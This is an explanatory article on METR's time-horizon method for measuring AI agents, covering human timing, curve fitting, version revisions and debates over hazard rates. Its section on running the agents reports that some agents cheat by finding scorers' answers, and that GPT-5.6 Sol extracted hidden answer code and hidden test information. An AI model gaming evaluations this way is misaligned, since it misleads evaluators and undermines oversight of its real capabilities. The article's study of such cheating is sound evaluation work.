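One of the shortest tasks, choosing which of four file names belongs to a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

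METR writes the tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, and none requires working with other people. The very short SWAA tasks are included to measure old models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task that takes a person more than a minute, so without SWAA they would have had no measurable horizon. SWAA was written without knowledge of how any model performed on it, to avoid favouring some models over others.

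### Timing people

Most of the people METR times are contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR records their screens to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff answer the SWAA questions in a web app that can time them to a fraction of a second. RE-Bench instead gives everyone eight hours to score as highly as possible, so the human time is eight hours by definition. The pass mark is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

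The contractors know their field but have never seen the project before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its latest results, compares them to new hires or freelancers. Their unfamiliarity with the project makes them much slower. When METR gave contractors some real problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Even on self-contained tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

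If several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n completion times. For times of 30, 60 and 240 minutes, this gives 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. Completion times tend to have a long tail of slow attempts, and the geometric mean keeps one slow person from dominating the result. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicts AI performance better than the ordinary average does. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

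Failed attempts do not count, and only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues leave out the failures because using them properly would require many more attempts at each task, and because people often fail for reasons that have little to do with the task's difficulty for an AI. Some lacked a particular skill or got bored. The pay scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

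Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter, though. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and two others give up after five. METR's rule gives 2.4 hours. If the two who gave up would have needed at least five hours, the geometric mean for all four people would be at least 3.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. When they calculated a time horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for AI, they got only about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying the contractors for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low because of the pay scheme, but it shows how much the treatment of failures can matter.

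### Tasks without a valid time

When nobody has tried a task, or too few people have succeeded at it, METR uses an expert's estimate, based on things like the length of similar tasks and how long people took when checking the task for errors. In the first paper, 21 of 169 tasks had estimated times. For version 1.1, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share at 29% of the 228 tasks. Estimates are most common among the longest tasks, because timing those is expensive. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR has timed people on only five.

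In a March note on its statistical model, METR (2026) used tasks with both estimates and timed attempts to work out how noisy each measure is. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take anywhere from two to 32 hours. Single timed attempts were a little better, with 80% within a factor of three. By the same calculation, the geometric mean of four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.65 in 80% of cases.

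METR also timed contractors on four SWE-bench Verified tasks with the same "under 15 minutes" label as the matplotlib bug. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, so part of the difference comes from that assumption rather than from bad guesses.

### Running the agents

METR connects each model to a scaffold that lets it run Python code and type commands. It first tries this agent on a small separate set of tasks to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts every task several times, within token and time limits. The first paper used eight runs per task, and METR now uses six.

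Each run either passes or fails. On tasks with a graded score, the agent passes only if it reaches the same target as the people did. When Kwa and colleagues used graded scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They prefer pass or fail because earning half marks on average is easier than matching human performance half the time.

Some agents pass tasks by cheating, for example by finding the answers that the scoring program uses. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones. If the agent cheated, METR counts the run as a failure.

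That rule had little effect on most results, but it made GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that the model had extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer in one task and secretly obtained information about hidden tests in another. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) if the cheating runs counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that excluding these runs was not a solution either, because it would have discarded data from some of the most informative tasks.

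Neither figure measures how well the model would do if it followed the rules. The model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. The higher figure is at least nine times the length of any task in the collection, and it depends on counting a stolen answer as evidence that the model could have worked it out.

### From success rates to a time horizon

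METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task with a human time of t minutes, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when success and failure are equally likely. The intercept α is the log-odds for a one-minute task. The slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. This logistic model has the same form as some models in item response theory, the statistics of exams. Exam models usually estimate each question's difficulty from who gets it right, whereas METR sets a task's difficulty to the logarithm of its human time.

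Suppose an agent has an intercept of 3.6 and a slope of 0.6. The model then predicts these success rates:

| Human time | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.6 | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |
| 17 hours | −2.4 | 8% |

To get a time horizon, METR runs the formula backwards. The human time at which the agent succeeds with probability p is

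t = 2^((α − ln(p / (1 − p))) / β)

At 50%, the logarithm is 0, so t is 2^(3.6/0.6) = 2⁶ = 64 minutes. At 80%, the odds are four to one and ln 4 is about 1.386, so t is 2^((3.6 − 1.386)/0.6) = 2^3.69, or about 13 minutes.

The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it is for any agent with a slope of 0.6. With a slope of 1, it would be well over a third. Because one slope describes the whole curve, an agent that improves only on long tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even though it has not become worse at any task.

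The formula also gives a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, but METR does not report such figures. In its January note, METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty. If 2% were impossible because of mistakes in how they were written, no AI could reach 99% success at any length.

When fitting the curve, METR gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. It sorts tasks into families and gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly samples families, tasks and runs with replacement and refits the curve each time. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

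These intervals often run from half the estimate to double it, mainly because tasks with the same human time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. But an unusually easy selection of tasks would raise every model's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the rate of progress than in any one model's figure.

### What a time horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster when they succeed, partly because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go, and they have less to look up. In AXRP's September 2025 interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, said that agents took something like 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks.

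An agent's chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Human times for separate jobs also can't be added together to make one long task. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would take a person a thousand hours, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work without talking to each other. The same applies to searching ten million words for one fact. METR's example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what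 has already been tried.

HORIZON, the benchmark of lengthened tasks, does the opposite of METR's rule when it joins several independent tasks into one and adds up their solution lengths. METR's rule is more sensible for measuring how well an agent can build on its own earlier work. Applying it still requires judgement, because people can also divide up a large software project, though less easily.

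A company also cannot safely hand over all its two-hour jobs to an agent with a two-hour horizon. The agent would fail half the time on tasks of that length, and some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, according to METR's January note. The two-hour figure applies only to the kinds of task that METR tests. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when it used the same method on tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer.

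### Why METR uses time instead of steps

Rein said in the interview that the number of actions a task requires is close to what METR wants to measure, but that counting them is "very problematic and mushy". As an earlier example showed, picking a date on a web page takes ten actions or three, depending on whether the page accepts typed dates. A person's completion time doesn't depend on how an experimenter divides the work into actions, and it applies equally to choosing a file name and training a neural network. METR can therefore put models as different as GPT-2 and GPT-5 on one scale, in units people already understand.

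Another option is to rate tasks by how many people can do them. Rein objects that ordinary benchmarks already measure this, and that it misses something important, since AI systems could solve olympiad mathematics problems while still struggling with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR times only people with the right expertise to try to separate a task's length from the knowledge it requires.

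Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out a drawback of doing this. People who can solve a simple differential equation may need only a couple of minutes, about as long as most people need to multiply 67 by 34. Measured by time, the two tasks are about equally difficult, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein agreed that this was an important question and said that METR had not systematically compared time with every alternative. Filan also mentioned Laidlaw's work on the effective horizon as another way to measure difficulty.

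Measuring human completion time also requires conventions, such as whom to hire and how much they should know about the project. These choices can change the result as much as redefining an action does. Time has the advantage that METR can apply the same conventions to hundreds of very different tasks.

### The first trend and version 1.1

The first paper covered models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. GPT-2 had a 50% time horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes in the paper's summary and 59 in the detailed results, and its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249). If that continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month,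 or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. They also noted that progress may have been faster since 2024.

By the end of 2025, METR had few tasks left that models failed. In January 2026, it released version 1.1 of its measurements, with 73 new tasks. It also removed 15 existing tasks and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could cheat too easily. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to new software for running the agents, which had a comparatively small effect.

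It then measured 14 models again. These are some of the results, in minutes, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

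Horizons fell for the older models and rose for most of the newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at about 196 days, but METR reused its old figures for the three oldest models instead of testing them again.

The models had not changed between the two versions, and METR attributes the steeper trend mainly to the new mix of tasks. The doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes. The intervals around it partly account for this, and the two versions' intervals overlap. But a difference of 34 days adds up over several doublings, so forecasts that extend the trend by years should allow for it.

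### Running out of long tasks

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which it added in February 2026, showed how imprecise the measurements had become. The estimated horizon, after a later correction, was 11 hours 59 minutes, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours. To locate the point where an agent's success rate falls to one half, METR needs many tasks on both sides of it. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so there was little evidence of where its limit was.

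Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20 hours. In METR's March note, removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available lowers the corrected estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply very good at this type of work.

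Errors in the human times probably also push the estimate up, because the tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose times were overestimated. METR's rough adjustments for this lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate by 25% to 40% under its standard model, though it warns against relying on those numbers.

The correction on 3 March 2026 removed a penalty for steep slopes from METR's fitting program. The penalty had made every curve a little too flat. In the worked example, the agent has a 77% chance of success at 16 minutes and reaches 50% at 64 minutes. With a slope of 0.5 instead of 0.6, a curve through the same point at 16 minutes would reach 50% at 84 minutes. The error was largest for strong models, because they had few results on long tasks to constrain the curve. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons.

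In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder, and none takes more than 30 hours. An estimate of 40 or 100 hours would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR would also have to find experienced programmers who could spare a month, and many of them would probably fail tasks this long.

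## How success falls as tasks get longer

The shape of the curve relating success to task length affects estimates of which tasks an agent can do with high reliability, as well as estimates of how it performs on very long tasks. Depending on which curve is right, an agent with a 50% time horizon of an hour might reach 99% success on tasks of about a minute, or only on tasks of a few seconds.

### Independent steps

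The simplest model is the one behind the earlier calculations of learning cost. An agent that gets each of n steps right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability

p^n

With a 1% error rate per step, this falls to 50% at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps an agent can complete with success rate s:

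n = ln s / ln p

When errors are rare, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles it.

| Error rate per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 22 | 69 |
| 0.5% | 45 | 138 |
| 0.1% | 223 | 693 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can hide progress. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a single question, but it doubles the length of the tasks an agent can complete.

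The formula relies on the strong assumptions that the error rate stays the same throughout the task and that the agent never recovers from a mistake.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to human time, which avoids having to count steps. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope, and the 50% time horizon, T₅₀, is the agent's half-life:

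success = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The horizon for any other success rate p is ln p / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon. This multiplier is 0.32 at 80%, 0.15 at 90% and about 0.015 at 99%. An agent with a one-hour half-life therefore has a horizon of 19 minutes at 80%, 9 minutes at 90% and 52 seconds at 99%. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon about ten times shorter. If horizons double every seven months, Ord estimates that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

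Ord fitted these curves to METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, though they have one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15. The model fits people's results less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, from which the model predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate there was above 20%.

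### Hazards that change during a task

A Weibull curve lets the hazard rise or fall:

success = e^(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. A falling hazard means that an agent that has not yet failed is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

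Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve to METR's data and found k below 1 for every AI model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate.

The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon and a large difference far from it. These figures are for an agent with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, using the logistic slope from the earlier worked example:

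| | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 56 seconds | 19 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 21 minutes | 13 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 64 minutes | 64 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Success at 4 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 23% | 20% |
| Success at 17 hours | 0.002% | 8% | 3% |

METR's data don't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is better. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic curve for another seven. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a stricter test of each curve's predictions on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model did best, followed by the Weibull and METR's standard logistic curve, which did about equally well. Yet according to Ord, the Weibull curve in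 Hamilton's fits gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to measure such rare failures well enough to choose between the curves.

Failures on very easy tasks can also distort the estimate for long ones. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve can't fit both occasional failures on trivial tasks and a steep decline on longer ones, so those failures flatten the whole curve and raise its predicted success rate on long tasks.

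### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

The first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task didn't require them to know anything more.

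Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. The probability of getting a turn right, p, was therefore not constant for these models.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers had no errors, the smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, presumably because the text was longer, but models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell even for the largest models. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern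 of mistakes.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the set-up removed their earlier reasoning from the record. For a model without reasoning, hiding all but the most recent turns helped. Asking models to check their previous totals had mixed results, partly because the checks used up space and introduced new errors.

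Self-conditioning can't explain the decline in flawless runs, because no earlier mistake can have caused the first one in a run. It matters in tasks where an agent can still succeed after a mistake, because it makes another mistake more likely and recovery harder. Sinha and colleagues judged that 20% to 48% of failures in three sets of more realistic agent tasks looked like self-conditioning. That evidence is weaker, because an agent may also repeat itself when a task is beyond its ability.

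Another test measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

If every addition had the same chance of error, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. Agents take about 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks, and at that error rate a 50-step task would fail only 0.5% of the time. Simple slips therefore seem unlikely to account for most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks, even though one action in a software task can involve many small operations.

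### A smooth curve without compounding errors

Success can decline smoothly with task length even if an agent never makes a random mistake. Suppose it always solves some tasks and never solves others, and the solvable ones make up 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its average success rate then falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Even the half-life formula could arise this way, if each extra minute of work had the same chance of requiring a skill the agent lacks.

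*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes another model without steps. Bradley–Terry scores resemble chess ratings, and they give the probability that one player beats another. If the agent's score is its 50% horizon h and the task's score is its human time t, the agent wins with probability

h / (h + t)

This is a logistic curve with a fixed slope. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, which matches METR's estimates of 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In this model, a long task is comparable to a strong opponent. The model doesn't specify when or why the agent fails.

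Repeated runs help distinguish random failure from mixed difficulty. If an agent had an even chance of success on every task near its horizon, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. But in METR's tests, GPT-5's runs all had the same result on about two thirds of such tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely, in sets of repeated runs by 26 AI models. In 83% of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the chance of success had depended only on how long a task takes humans, and the runs had been independent, this would still have happened in about 60% of the sets, because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model. The difference between 83% and 60% is strong evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for the same AI model.

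Such differences can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It succeeds at 43% of one-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same half-life, the two-hour rate would be the square of the one-hour rate, or 18%. The average hazard falls because most of the success on long tasks comes from the easier kind, even though the hazard within each task stays constant.

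Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also complicate the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled these differences. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes when averaged over easy and hard tasks. Moss argued that METR's estimate of 15 minutes was therefore far too high for a randomly chosen task. METR's researchers replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, because they fit it to all the runs at each length. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figure describes a task of average difficulty.

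The estimates still disagreed. A statistician who works with METR built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for the strongest AI models, while Moss's were roughly a tenth of METR's. The statistician suspected that the main difference was how the analyses handled tasks that nobody had timed. Even the 80% horizon, let alone the 99% one, is therefore much less certain than METR's single figure suggests.

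### What repeated runs show about the hazard

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths can't show whether the hazard falls during a task. Any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or equally from tasks whose hazards rise. Hamilton's values of k below 1 therefore do not show that agents become more reliable as they progress through a task.

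Zhao's alternative uses the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Two successes at a one-hour task are then exactly as likely as one success at a two-hour task, because both require the agent to survive two hours' worth of risk. For other values of k within a task, the rule becomes

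chance of two successes at length t = chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t

In the first release of METR's data, two successes were more common than they would be under a constant hazard. Zhao estimates 1/k at 0.27 for GPT-5, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.48. By that estimate, two successes at a one-hour task were about as likely as one success at a 72-minute task. The intervals for the five strongest models in that release all lay below 1, which implies that k is above 1, the opposite of Hamilton's result.

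Zhao cites a related figure that supports the same conclusion. On average across models, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the hazard were constant within each task, it would be four times shorter.

The case for a rising hazard is weaker in version 1.1 of METR's data. When Zhao used all the tasks, the interval lay below 1 for nine of the ten strongest models, but it did so for none with only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed, which the data can't confirm.

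Even a reliable value above 1 would have two possible explanations. The agent might become more likely to fail as it works, or a two-hour task might be more than twice as hard as a one-hour task from the beginning. METR does not test the same task at several lengths, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhao concludes more firmly that neither release provides evidence that the hazard falls within a task.

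### What error recovery changes

In the p^n model, the first mistake ends the attempt. Suppose instead that an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then cause a fatal error, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, ignoring the extra steps that repairs take. The success curve stays exponential, with a longer half-life, because the fatal error rate is still constant. A good fit to a constant hazard rate is therefore also consistent with agents that repair a fixed share of their mistakes, though Ord read it as a sign that agents are poor at recovering from them.

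Recovery from mistakes changes the shape of the curve only if it becomes easier or harder during the task. An agent that writes good tests early on may catch more of its later mistakes, which would lower the hazard over time. Hidden faults in early work, or self-conditioning, would raise it. Hamilton suggests that people's low k reflects better error correction. That may be true, but METR's human results also combine people of different ability, and averaging over them would lower k even if each person's hazard stayed constant.

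The logistic and Bradley–Terry models don't represent the individual steps of a task, so they can't represent recovery from mistakes separately. Better recovery appears as a longer horizon and possibly a different slope. It could also make repeated runs agree more often, because an agent that repairs its random slips will fail mainly at tasks it can't do on any run.

Zhao proposes separating these effects by running agents repeatedly on increasingly long opening portions of the same task and inserting errors into some runs. Comparing results across the portions would show whether the hazard changes as the work continues, and the inserted errors would show how often the agent recovers.

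## How well human time predicts difficulty for AI

Human time is a good measure of difficulty for AI only if AI systems fail more often at tasks that take people longer. A calculator doesn't fit this pattern. Multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper takes a person about four times as long as multiplying two two-digit numbers, but a calculator does both instantly and fails only when the answer is too long for it. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (2025), an essay by the LessWrong user shash42, used a similar comparison to question METR's method. On METR's own tasks, AI systems do fail more often as human time increases, but unevenly, and the link is weaker in some other kinds of work.

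### Difficulty inferred from passes and failures

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. They estimated each task's latent difficulty, θ, mainly from which systems passed it and how often. A task that only the newest systems pass has a high θ, and a task that nearly all of them pass has a low one. In simplified form, their main model is

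log-odds of success = α − β × θ

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here α is the AI system's ability, β is a slope shared by all the systems, and t is the task's human time. The function f converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and it can't decrease, so longer tasks never count as easier on average. The last two terms allow difficulty to vary among tasks of the same length and to be similar among tasks from the same family. The full model also accounts for agreement between repeated runs.

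The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects a time horizon. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, which is typical of METR's data, a tenfold increase in human time lowers the log-odds of success by 2. A system with a 30-minute horizon should then pass 88% of three-minute tasks. If the log-odds fell by only 0.4 between 3 and 30 minutes, the same system would pass 60% of them. Raising a system's horizon from three to 30 minutes would also take an improvement of only 0.4 in log-odds, compared with 2 for a tenfold increase elsewhere on the scale.

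Nguyen and Fithian use "predictiveness" for how well human time predicts AI success. "Comparability" is whether the same ratio of human times means the same difference in difficulty everywhere on the scale. A scale can be predictive without being comparable. If difficulty always rose with human time but rose twice as fast above one hour, time would predict success well, yet doubling it would add more difficulty for long tasks than for short ones. On METR's tasks, predictiveness is strong overall but weak between 2 and 30 minutes. That weak stretch also breaks comparability, because difficulty for AI rises much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

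One possible cause is the time METR's contractors spent reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which can make a trivial task look like a ten-minute one.

To check that the spline had not just fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions on 12 metrics, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks, and the spline did better than a straight line on all 12. But most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it was small enough to be due to chance. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same success curves. The flat stretch is therefore a reason to be careful with the GPT-4-era part of METR's chart, but it matters much less for recent systems.

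### Why the ability scores reproduce METR's chart

The ability score α does not involve minutes. Yet when Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The spline model's own time horizons matched visibly less closely.

This happens because the models turn ability into a horizon differently. In a straight-line model with a shared slope, the logarithm of the horizon is α/β. The spline model also applies the inverse of the curve f to α/β, and the flat stretch of f changes the result for horizons of 2 to 30 minutes. The rescaled ability scores omit that step. A system's ability depends on its results on every task, so a bend that affects only some tasks barely changes it. METR's method may therefore be measuring general ability on its tasks, expressed in units of human time. The match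 would have been worse if the curve had bent more, and it may not hold for longer tasks.

In December 2025, shash42 had similarly recovered the same exponential trend using only each model's overall success rate, the lengths of the tasks and a fixed slope, without knowing which tasks any model had passed. shash42 suggested that the trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. A METR researcher replied in the comments that other curves, including a deliberately crude one, give the same trend. By this account, horizons grew exponentially because task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, models' overall scores rose at a roughly steady rate, and models consistently did worse on longer tasks.

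Another commenter pointed out that the choice of units greatly affects how large progress looks. o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 66%, 70% and 75% on the tasks, which looks like modest improvement, but the same results gave Opus 4.5 a horizon in hours about three times as long as o3's. The comparison in hours is meaningful only if longer tasks really are harder.

Human time predicts difficulty less well among tasks that are hard for current agents than across the full range of tasks. It explained 83% of the variation in average success across METR's original tasks. When a commenter removed SWAA, the set of single decisions that take people a few seconds, this fell to about 51%, although the slope barely changed. METR's side replied that any correlation weakens over a narrower range of lengths, and that it built SWAA to widen the range. Including SWAA is reasonable for establishing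 a trend from GPT-2 onwards, but the lower figure is more relevant for predicting which one-hour and four-hour tasks an agent can do.

### Other kinds of task

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to published results from other benchmarks. METR considered a time horizon meaningless for a benchmark if the slope was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with about 1.8 on METR's own tasks.

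| Benchmark | Measure of length or size | Link with AI success |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | Human time | Strong |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | Human time | Apparently strong for GPT-4 Turbo, weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video-MME, questions about videos | Length of the video | Weak |
| CG-Bench, questions about videos | Length of the relevant scenes | Very weak or none |
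| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | Price of the job | Not significant for o1 |

On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. Irrelevant footage does not seem to explain the weak link between video length and difficulty, because on CG-Bench each doubling of the relevant footage lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by only 0.9 percentage points (95% interval: a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3). METR suspects that questions about long videos need no more steps of reasoning than questions about short ones.

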